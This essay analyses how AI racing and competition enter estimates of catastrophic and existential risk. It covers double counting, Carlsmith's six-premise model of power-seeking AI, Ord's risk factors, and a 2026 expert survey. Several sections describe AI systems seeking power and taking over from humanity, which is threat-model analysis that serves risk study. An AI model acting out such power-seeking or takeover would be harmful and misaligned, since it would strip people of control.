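Their amplifiers also overlap. They write that collective action problems often arise from competitive pressure, and that this pressure may lead companies to knowingly release unsafe systems, which is their definition of indifference. An analyst who attributed the same release to both racing and indifference would count it twice by adding the two figures.

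*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 systemic risks separately from 50 sources of risk. It includes "dangerous development races" among the sources, although its description of the security risk also mentions arms races.

### The cost of leaving out the row

A funder who looks only at the list of catastrophes may never consider a programme to ease the race. In the invented example from the first section, rogue AI tops the list at 6%, although ending the race would remove seven percentage points of risk. The list also omits the 1% chance of a race-only catastrophe, so its total is 12% instead of 13%. This is the reverse of double counting, since some catastrophes are left out of the total.

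A second table can show how much racing contributes by listing how far the first table's total would fall if each risk factor disappeared. The philosopher Toby Ord measures the contribution of great-power war in much the same way. Racing would score six points, the same as rogue AI. Critch and Krueger make practical use of their second tier in this way, though without numbers. They warn that better methods for making one AI system serve one person could make competing developers more willing to deploy, and so worsen a race. They also argue that research teams would have less incentive to race if different groups shared the oversight of AI.

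The second table does not help with race-only catastrophes, because it measures changes in the rows of the first table, and these catastrophes have no row there to which a multiplier could apply. Racing still scores six points instead of the correct seven, and the total stays at 12%.

How much is lost depends on how broad the pathways are, and uncoordinated development is a very broad one. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person, organisation or system is the cause. For most stories of that kind, the answer to Critch and Krueger's first question would be "yes". A defender of the two tiers could therefore say that few extinctions are race-only.

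Some harms from racing would still not fit any of the scheme's categories. A nuclear war that began because AI had undermined deterrence need not involve a prepotent system. Critch and Krueger also exclude cases in which humanity could have prevented its extinction at every point but never did, and a collective failure to stop racing might end that way. They exclude futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates or goes permanently wrong as well.

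An analyst can recover these cases only by adding pathways, such as war, to the first table. The new rows need names that describe what happens, because readers could again be unsure whether a row called "competition" counts cases by pathway or by cause.

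## Competition inside a single chain of probabilities

An estimate can include the effects of competition without listing competition as a risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It covers only this pathway, rogue AI, and divides it into six premises that lead to the catastrophe if all of them hold. None of the premises mentions competition, but competition affects the probability of several of them.

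### The six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. "Advanced" means that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. "Strategically aware" means that they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people.

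| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
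| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

These figures were Carlsmith's judgment in April 2021, and he called them unstable. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't include new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell whether a change in his view of competition contributed to the increase.

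### Where competition enters

Competition has the weakest connection to premise 2. Carlsmith supports that premise mainly by arguing that an AI system that can plan can do more of the work people want done, which would be true even without rivals. But he includes business, military and political strategy in that work, and in those fields much of a better planner's value is the advantage it gives over someone else.

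Carlsmith explicitly connects competition to premise 3, because that premise depends partly on what developers find attractive to deploy. In a section on externalities and competition, he describes a cycle of safety cuts that presses every developer to accept more risk or drop out, much as Grey and Segerie do. He later lists "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" among the reasons people might knowingly deploy a system that could seek power.

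For premise 4, he expects the less responsible developers to use risky systems first and the others to feel pressure to follow. He compares the systems to chimpanzees engineered to be smarter than people. The chimpanzees would design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if they could get more that way. Anyone who refused to use them would lose elections and fall behind business and military competitors.

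Premise 5 is about whether people manage to correct the problem. Carlsmith thinks they might, since serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. But developers may ignore early warnings to gain a competitive advantage. Safer methods may also cost more money or make a system less capable, which researchers call an "alignment tax". Without strong coordination, this tax puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, as well as anyone using safe AI systems to defend against unsafe ones.

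Some of the dangers in these passages would remain without a race. A company with no competitors could still deploy a risky system because it would keep the profit while other people bore most of the harm. And the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is careless, even if none is trying to beat the others. An analyst who blamed the race for all of these dangers would overstate the risk attributable to it.

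### Why one cause can affect several steps

Carlsmith's calculation uses the chain rule of probability:

P(all six premises) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given that". The product is the probability that all six premises hold. Competition may have made three or four of them more likely, but each catastrophe is still counted only once. The premises are stages of the same catastrophe, unlike the entries on a list of risks, which are alternative ways for things to go wrong.

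The number of steps that competition affects therefore depends partly on how the argument is divided. In an appendix, Carlsmith condenses it into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. The shorter version combines the incentives with the difficulty of building safe systems, and combines the last three steps into one. Competition affects two steps in this version, and the total is almost the same.

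However, the effects of racing on successive steps do multiply. Suppose Carlsmith's figures described a world in which racing was certain, and that without racing the probability would fall from 40% to 30% for premise 3, from 65% to 50% for premise 4, and from 40% to 30% for premise 5. (The lower figures are invented.) The probability of catastrophe would then be 2.2% instead of 5.1%. Racing makes each of the three steps at most a third more likely, but it makes the catastrophe 2.3 times as likely. The overall multiplier for steps in a chain is the product of the separate multipliers, whereas for alternatives such as the five types of deployment in ARCHES it is an average of them.

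Each probability also has to account for what the earlier steps imply about competition. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of happening, and each of two steps has a probability of 80% with a race and 40% without one. The first step then has a probability of 60%. If it happens, the probability of a race rises from one half to two thirds, which raises the probability of the second step from 60% to about 67%. The chance of both steps is therefore 40%, whereas using 60% for each would give 36%.

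This mistake makes the estimate too low, whereas double counting makes it too high. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that the report's way of dividing up the risk could bias people towards low estimates, because it has them consider how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith acknowledges that long chains can introduce bias, but points out that short ones can hide how many things have to go wrong.

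Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises without the conditions. This doesn't affect his argument, which is about the support for premises 3 and 4, but the probabilities can be multiplied only if the conditions are kept. He argues that even if power would help an AI system achieve many goals, the system may not be willing to disempower humanity to get it. Money is useful to most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

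If Thorstad is right, racing adds less risk on this pathway, even if it multiplies the risk by the same factor. Suppose his objection lowered the probability of premise 3 to a quarter of its value in both of the worlds above. The risk would be 1.3% with racing and 0.6% without it. Racing would still make the catastrophe 2.3 times as likely, but the risk attributable to racing would fall from 2.9 percentage points to 0.7.

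### Multiplying for the race a second time

Double counting can also happen without any list to add up, when someone multiplies an estimate by the effect of racing although the estimate already assumes a race. Suppose the risk of a rogue-AI catastrophe is 3% without racing and 6% with it, and racing is 80% likely. These numbers are again invented. The estimate is the weighted average:

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 3% = 5.4%

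The multiplier of 2 compares a world with racing to a world without it, so it applies only to the 3% risk without racing. A reader who doubles the 5.4% to account for the race gets 10.8%, which is more than the 6% risk if racing were certain.

In general, if p is the risk without racing, m the multiplier and q the probability of racing, the estimate is p(1 − q + qm). The correct adjustment for a race that turns out to be certain depends on q:

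| Probability of racing in the estimate | Estimate | Correct factor if racing is certain | Result of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 2 | 6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 1.33 | 9% |
| 80% | 5.4% | 1.11 | 10.8% |
| 100% | 6% | 1 | 12% |

Doubling gives the right answer only in the first row, where the estimator assumed that there would be no race.

This error can be larger than the error from adding a separate row for racing. In the example, racing accounts for 2.4 of the 5.4 points, so adding them again would give 7.8%. An extra row of this kind can at most double the total, but applying the multiplier a second time makes the total too high by the full multiplier, or five times too high if the multiplier is 5.

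Doubling Carlsmith's 5% because AI companies are racing would create the same problem. His reasons for premises 3 and 4 already include competitive pressure, and he wrote that he was pessimistic about international coordination. His later figure of more than 10% is his revised estimate for the whole chain, so doubling that for the race would also be wrong.

The mistake breaks a rule from a later essay by Carlsmith, who wrote in 2023 that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. This is because a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone might start at 5.4%, think a race is 80% likely, and plan to double their estimate if they see one. They would then have an 80% chance of ending up at 10.8%, so their later estimates would average at least 8.6%. The consistent plan is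 to move to 6% if there is a race and to 3% if there is not, which averages 5.4%.

The essay also describes a case where such an adjustment might have been justified. Carlsmith wrote that people had worried for years about "race dynamics" in AI, and then Google went into a "Code Red" over AI and the head of Microsoft announced that the race was starting. Someone who had expected no race would have had good reason to raise their estimate a lot, but someone who had already thought a race 80% likely should have raised it only slightly.

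### Stating the assumed level of competition

To prevent this error, estimators have to state what level of competition they assumed. A reader who knows that the 5.4% is based on an 80% chance of racing, and who accepts a multiplier of 2, can divide by 1.8 to recover the 3% risk without racing. Without that information, the reader cannot tell which row of the table applies. Publishing the risk with racing, the risk without it and the probability of racing is clearer still. Carlsmith gives none of these three figures, so his report does not show how far the 5% would fall if competition eased.

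"Without racing" also needs to be defined. It could mean an international treaty, a single developer with no rivals, or many developers who compete on price but not on safety. Because Carlsmith treats the number of developers as a separate risk factor, a treaty that left a hundred developers working might reduce the risk less than one that left two.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, attaches his estimates to conditions of this sort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows about ten years of work on safety, and at 75% under Plan E, in which there is almost no dedicated safety effort. In the plans between these, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, or the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Each estimate already assumes the conditions of its plan, so a reader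 has no reason to raise the 75% to account for companies being in a hurry. However, the ratio of 75 to 7 does not measure the effect of racing alone, because the plans also differ in how much effort people put into safety.

### What the chain leaves out

Carlsmith suggests raising his 5% by a percentage point or two to cover takeovers that do not fit all six premises. His estimate excludes catastrophes from misuse, in which AI gives people dangerous power, and from most accidents, including those in which a system's faulty objectives do great harm without leading it to seek power. A race could make both kinds of catastrophe more likely.

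The invented example at the start of the report shows how much this can matter. It used the same 3% and 6% for rogue AI, but also included misuse, accidents and a race-only catastrophe. If racing is 80% likely, the total risk in that example is 11.6%, and racing accounts for 5.6 points of it. Only 2.4 of those points come from rogue AI. To calculate the other 3.2, an analyst would have to estimate the effect of racing on each of the other pathways separately, because a multiplier for rogue AI doesn't measure how much a race helps terrorists or makes a laboratory careless.

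## Great-power war in Toby Ord's estimates

Whereas Carlsmith estimated a single pathway, Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, covers existential risks of every kind, from asteroids to AI, and estimates how much one cause, war between great powers, contributes to all of them together. Ord, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls a catastrophe existential if it destroys humanity's long-term potential. That could mean extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. He gives each risk a probability for the next hundred years:

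| Risk | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
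| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Great-power war has no row of its own in Ord's table of existential risks. Some such wars would fall under "nuclear war", but Ord thinks great-power war also raises other risks, and he attributes perhaps a tenth of total existential risk to it.

Ord offers the figures as orders of magnitude and warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds even that level of precision surprising for such a subject. The figures also account for the efforts Ord expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity carried on as it does now, he would put the total risk at about one in three.

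### How separate risks combine

The rows add up to 19%, but this sum counts twice any future in which two of the dangers would each have been enough to destroy humanity's potential. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This gives 17.8% for the rows in the table. Ord's total of one in six is even lower, but he rounded the rows too heavily for the difference to mean much.

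Removing a large risk can also do more good than its share of the total suggests. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one of 50% and one of 10%. The probability of escaping both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, so the total risk is 55%, not 60%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 45 percentage points, to 10%, while removing the smaller one lowers it by only five points, to 50%. Removing the larger risk therefore does nine times as much good, although that risk is only five times as likely.

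This happens because removing a risk only helps in futures that the other risk would have spared. Someone who removes the 10% risk saves humanity from it, but half of the time the other catastrophe comes anyway. For two independent risks with probabilities a and b, the ratio of the two benefits is

a(1 − b) / b(1 − a)

which is the ratio of their odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, hence the factor of nine. The effect is small when both risks are small. In Ord's table, unaligned AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic that destroys humanity's potential, and removing it would lower the total by 3.2 times as much, if all the risks are independent.

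The benefit of removing a risk also depends on how the risks are related. If the 10% catastrophe could only happen in futures where the 50% one also happened, removing it would achieve nothing, because the total risk would be 50% either way. Removing the larger risk would still lower the total to 10%. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a training programme, explains in a note on Ord's chapter that a high correlation between risks makes the most probable ones matter disproportionately. It otherwise calls his mathematics of combined risks "very solid".

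Risks can be correlated in this way because they share a cause. Two independent risks of 10% each give a 19% chance of at least one catastrophe. Now consider a war that has a 50% chance of breaking out, where each risk is 20% if it does and zero if it doesn't. Each risk is still 10% overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 18%, because the two are more likely to happen in the same future.

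### Measuring a risk factor

Ord defines an existential risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the idea to AI systems already in use or expected soon, and its definition includes anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond. Ord calls the opposite a security factor and suggests education, peace and prosperity as possible examples.

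To measure a factor, he compares the probability of an existential catastrophe, X, at three values of the factor, f: the status quo, the minimum and the maximum. The amount of existing risk that depends on the factor is

P(X | f = status quo) − P(X | f = minimum)

and the amount by which the risk could still grow is

P(X | f = maximum) − P(X | f = status quo)

The first formula gives the factor's attributable risk, counted by cause. Ord borrowed the approach from studies of the global burden of disease, which estimate, for example, how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked.

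For great-power war, the status quo is the present chance of such a war this century, and the minimum is zero. Ord puts total existential risk at 16.7%. If a tenth of that depends on great-power war, removing the chance of war would lower the total to 15%, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points.

Ord's estimate of a tenth does not determine how much a war would raise the total risk, because that also depends on how likely war already is. Suppose the 1.7 percentage points come entirely from futures in which a war happens. If war has a 50% chance, the total risk would rise to 18.3% if war became certain. If war has only a 10% chance, the same 1.7 points come from far fewer futures, so the total would rise to 31.7%. A factor that contributes modestly today may therefore still be very dangerous if it gets worse.

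Ord argues that a risk factor's contribution can be compared directly with the probability of a risk, since both are percentages of the same kind. Great-power war contributes 1.7 percentage points, more than the combined 0.3% risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He concludes that people who work to prevent such wars may be reducing existential risk substantially, even if they don't think of their work that way.

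The comparison doesn't justify adding the figures. The nuclear-war row is only 0.1%, so even if great-power war caused all of it, at least 1.6 of the 1.7 percentage points would have to come from catastrophes in other rows, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that a government deployed in haste. Adding 1.7 to the total would give 18.3% and count those catastrophes twice. Great-power war also doesn't need a small extra row for catastrophes that belong only to it, as racing did in the invented example, because the rows for other and unforeseen risks should already include them.

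### A model of the same figure

Ord's tenth is a judgment. A later model by the pseudonymous poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, builds a comparable figure from separate steps. The result is a 1–2% chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100, which poppinfresh says agrees well with Ord's estimate. More than 99% of it comes from weapons that do not exist yet. In the model, someone probably develops such weapons (a chance of more than 50%), and two further steps depend on whether the great powers fight:

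| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys the weapons | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

These ranges show how easily an analyst could credit a war with too much. Take 60% for the development of the weapons. For the other two steps, take 20% and 5% without a war, and 50% and 10% with one. The risk is then 0.6% without a war and 3% with one. If a serious war between great powers has a 35% chance, which is poppinfresh's best guess, the overall risk from these weapons is

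0.35 × 3% + 0.65 × 0.6% = 1.44%

Futures with a war account for 1.05 points of this risk. Preventing the war would lower the risk by only 0.84 points, to 0.6%, because some of the catastrophes in those futures would have happened in peacetime too. Ord's measure is this 0.84-point fall. The post reaches its 1–2% by adding up several kinds of risk that war affects, including the accidental use of new weapons, so its total may include some catastrophes that peace would not prevent. Its agreement with Ord is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, especially as poppinfresh expects some of the inputs to change by a factor of ten with more research.

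The model also leaves out the effects of international tension that never leads to war. Tension could make governments cooperate less and develop dangerous weapons sooner. But it could also speed up work on defences, and countries that follow different policies are less likely to make the same mistake. poppinfresh was unsure of the net effect, so gave no estimate. A race between states to develop AI is partly an example of this tension, so the model is of little help in estimating how dangerous such a race would be.

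### An AI race as a risk factor

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord, like Carlsmith, treats racing as an influence on an existing estimate, not as a separate risk with its own number. He describes substantial racing between OpenAI and DeepMind in the first years after he wrote *The Precipice*, with Anthropic joining later, and then a race between Microsoft and Google in 2023. He fears that these larger companies will push AI developers into riskier deployments, resist useful regulation and make it harder to stop if a system becomes too dangerous. But he also sees improvements, especially in governance, and gives no new figure to replace his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI.

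Applying Ord's formulas to the AI race requires a value for the status quo. The great powers are not at war with each other, so the status quo for war is the probability that they go to war. The AI race is already under way, so its status quo also has to include how intense the race is. Ord's estimates include the response he expects, so if governments are likely to restrain the race, the status quo should include that likelihood rather than assume that today's intensity continues for a century.

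The minimum is harder to define for a race than for a war. "No war" is also imprecise, because no list of great powers is universally accepted, as poppinfresh notes, and a world without fighting might still be full of armies preparing for it. But people can usually tell whether two countries are at war. The end of a race is not marked by any event that clear, because companies could stop sacrificing caution for speed and still compete to make better products.

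Whether an AI race seems to exist can depend on the indicator used. In early 2022, poppinfresh argued that military AI was not yet an arms race, because rivals were not rapidly raising their military spending and production together. One estimate put the US Defense Department's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Measured by military budgets, the race would have been near its minimum in the same period in which Ord describes racing between AI companies.

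The minimum is also not necessarily the safest value. Ord acknowledges that some variables raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another, and that these need a more complex treatment than ordinary risk factors. Competition may be one of them. In an invented example, the risk is 13% at the present level of competition, 6% with mild competition and 8% at the minimum, where there is a single developer whose power nobody could check. Competition then contributes five percentage points of risk measured from the minimum, but easing it to the mild level would remove seven.

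MichaelA points out that Ord mostly discusses AI systems that seize control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI, without making clear whether the 1 in 10 in the AI row includes them. If it doesn't, Ord's estimate, like Carlsmith's, leaves out some of the risk that racing adds.

### Objections to the notion

*A critique of The Precipice* accepts the idea of a risk factor but objects that Ord never explains how much weight it should have relative to his other ways of ranking risks. It gives the example of one person who puts AI first because it has the highest probability and might give no warning, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks. The critique argues that Ord's chapter gives no way to settle this disagreement without arbitrary choices.

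Ord's measure resolves part of the objection. The vulnerability that a nuclear war would leave can be expressed in percentage points of existential risk, so it need not be a separate argument with its own weight. The two people would still have to agree on the number of points, and on how much timing and warning should matter. The critics also question Ord's rule that, when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, each should receive resources in proportion to its contribution to the total. They found the rule only as an unproved conjecture in the source he credits. Applying it to rows and factors together would also cause double counting, because the rows would receive 100% of the budget and great-power war another 10%.

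A different objection concerns the choice of factor. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey (2026) questions why research on AI and war has focused almost entirely on great powers. Civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states might make a great-power war more likely and increase the expected harm from terrorism and from a loss of control over AI. Kempkey does not compare the two kinds of conflict numerically. If a smaller war draws in the great powers, and their war leads to an existential catastrophe, preventing either war would have prevented the catastrophe, so its probability counts towards the contributions of both.

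The same is true of great-power war and the AI race. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a breakdown in relations between countries could intensify technological competition and so raise the risk from AI. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Great power conflict* suggests that competition over advanced AI could in turn make war more dangerous. Academics whom poppinfresh consulted objected to the model of great-power conflict partly because it probably lacked such feedback loops. Ord's formula still works for each factor alone, provided the estimate includes that factor's effects through the other.

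## The 2026 survey that rated competition beside 23 other risks

Ord left great-power war out of his table and estimated its contribution separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead included the AI race, as "competitive dynamics", among 24 AI risks that experts rated by how much harm each might cause by 2030. Competitive dynamics tied for first on average severity, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe.

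### How the experts rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study was published in June 2026.

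The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Sixty-eight people claimed expertise in competition. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 fields, so different but overlapping groups rated each risk.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

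| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
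| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

One kind of harm is enough for a risk to reach a level. If a risk could cause several kinds, the instructions were to use the highest level, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland.

This threshold for "catastrophic" is far lower than Grey and Segerie's, which is harm to about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. In the survey, a million deaths or a $100 billion loss with no deaths is enough. The losses need not come from a single event. One expert on cyberattacks applied the threshold as $20 billion a year over five years. The 16.6% for competition is therefore not comparable with Carlsmith's 5% or Ord's 1 in 10, which concern permanent losses for all of humanity.

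The experts distributed their points twice, once for each scenario. The "business as usual" scenario assumes that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumes that they make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

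To get one score per risk, the researchers average the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Every step on the scale counts equally in this average. Moving a point from "negligible" to "minor" raises the score as much as moving it from "severe" to "catastrophic", even though the second move can mean hundreds of thousands of extra deaths.

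### Competition's place in the ranking

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Probability with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
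| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

(For false information, Saeri and colleagues report only that all 24 risks stayed above 5% and that this was not one of the five that stayed above 10%.)

Competition and dangerous capabilities have the same mean severity, although competition's probability of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower. The means are equal because raters judged competition's less-than-catastrophic outcomes to be slightly more severe. Excluding catastrophes, mean severity is 3.19 for competition and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two has the higher probability of catastrophe.

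A risk can have a high mean severity without a high probability of catastrophe. The probability for AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) fell by eight points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%. The probability for governance failure was about 14%. Both were higher than the probability for false information, which is in the top five only because of its mean severity.

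The headline of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) does not reflect this distinction. The article also reports that the chances remained above 10% with mitigations, but this is true of only three of the five risks. Competition fell to 7%, and false information did not stay above 10% either.

### A risk defined by its effect on other risks

The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 descriptions of AI risks that researchers collected from 74 earlier lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts the descriptions into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Competitive dynamics is one of six subdomains under "Socioeconomic & Environmental", as is governance failure.

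The entry describes developers or states that race for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". It names no harm to people. A released system has to do something before it causes a catastrophe, and most of the things it could do have entries of their own:

| What happens after the release | Other entry it fits |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the system to build a weapon or attack computer networks | Weapons and cyberattacks |
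| The system pursues goals that conflict with those of its users | AI misalignment |
| The system fails in a critical application | Lack of capability or robustness |
| The system interacts with others, and a failure spreads among them | Multi-agent risks |

The entry for dangerous capabilities overlaps even more with the entry for competition. It covers mass harm caused by malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures, which roughly correspond to misuse, rogue AI and accidents. If a company rushes out a system with such capabilities and it causes a catastrophe in any of these ways, the catastrophe fits both entries.

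The list has no separate entry for war. A war over who will lead in AI could therefore be a race-only catastrophe, unless a rater put it under weapons because the armies used AI. But the competition entry mentions only unsafe releases, so a rater who followed the definition literally might not have counted such a war under any entry.

Experts rated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. For competition, that wording could mean only the harm that fits no other entry, or all the harm that would not happen without competition. An expert who rated unequal performance across groups similarly asked whether the question concerned the absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI.

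### The experts' reasons

The published comments show that some experts attributed harms to the risk that caused them. Saeri and colleagues selected three to five comments per risk, partly because each reflected a pattern among several experts. After reading other people's comments, one expert changed their score for competition, writing that "quite severe harm scenarios" trace back to it, including catastrophes that result from cutting corners on safety.

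Another expert on competition thought that industry could easily make the race less intense and so avoid some acute catastrophes, such as a rogue AI taking down critical infrastructure or a group of AI agents setting off a financial meltdown. Those examples already fall under the rows for misalignment and multi-agent risks.

One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, against an average of about 14%, reasoning that governance failure directly causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment. The expert gave the example of states secretly developing autonomous weapons that end up threatening people far beyond the intended conflict. If every rater counted a catastrophe under each risk that helped cause it, this one could appear under governance failure, competition, weapons and dangerous capabilities.

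Some of the overlap involves harm that has already occurred. An expert on competition assigned nothing to "minor" harm because of documented suicides involving chatbots, and considered competition a major factor because companies want to keep users engaged. An expert on the loss of human agency also cited suicides, as evidence that relying on AI for emotional support is dangerous. Each answer is reasonable for its own row, but the same deaths can support both scores. Likewise, one expert justified a high score for false information by citing the cost of scams, which have their own row.

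Other experts tried to avoid double counting. One who rated lack of transparency wrote that its effects were "better captured by follow-on risks" and gave it only a low chance of harm. Another described multi-agent risks mainly as a catalyst for other risks. If everyone who rated competition had reasoned like the transparency expert, its score would have been close to the probability of a catastrophe caused by the race alone.

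The published comments don't show how many raters used each method. If raters used different methods, their average measures neither quantity. In the earlier invented example, racing was 7% counted by cause and 1% counted by pathway. A panel split evenly between the two methods would average 4%, even if all its members agreed about every possible catastrophe. More survey rounds might not help, because experts can see how others scored a risk without knowing which catastrophes they included.

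The researchers treat competition partly as a cause. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". In the study's discussion, Saeri and colleagues describe competition and governance failure as conditions that put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Their abstract lists competition among the five most severe risks, but their executive summary and conclusion name only the other four, without explaining the omission.

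### What happens if a reader adds the rows

Saeri and colleagues do not add up their probabilities. The totals that follow are calculations from their published figures, not findings of the survey.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and the other six had more than 5%. The 24 probabilities therefore add up to more than 210% (18 × 10% + 6 × 5%). Using the exact figures for the five risks in the table raises this minimum to about 250%.

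The experts answered a separate question about each risk, and several catastrophes can happen in the same five years. Their estimates can therefore add up to more than 100% without error, but the total is not the probability of any event.

The top five rows are more likely to mislead, because they add up to 89.9%. This looks like a possible probability, and a reader could take it to mean that a catastrophe from one of these risks is almost certain. The actual chance of at least one depends on how the risks are related:

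| Relationship between the risks | All five | Without competition |
|---|---|---|
| No two can cause a catastrophe in the same period | 89.9% | 73.3% |
| Independent | 63.0% | 55.7% |
| Fully nested: a less likely catastrophe happens only if every more likely one does | 21.5% | 21.5% |

The row for competition adds 16.6 percentage points in the first case, 7.3 in the second and nothing in the third. Independence is a poor assumption for this row, because the definition of competition is about making unsafe releases more likely. If every catastrophe attributed to competition also fits one of the other four rows, leaving competition out would not change the total, however those four are related to each other.

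In the nested case, where the raters counted competition by cause and all of its catastrophes also involved dangerous capabilities, racing would account for 16.6 of the 21.5 points for dangerous capabilities, or 77%. Without racing, 4.9 points would remain, so the multiplier would be 21.5 / 4.9, or about 4.4. If the raters counted only race-only catastrophes, the 16.6% could not be used to estimate the multiplier. It would instead mean a one-in-six chance of a catastrophe that none of the other 23 entries covers.

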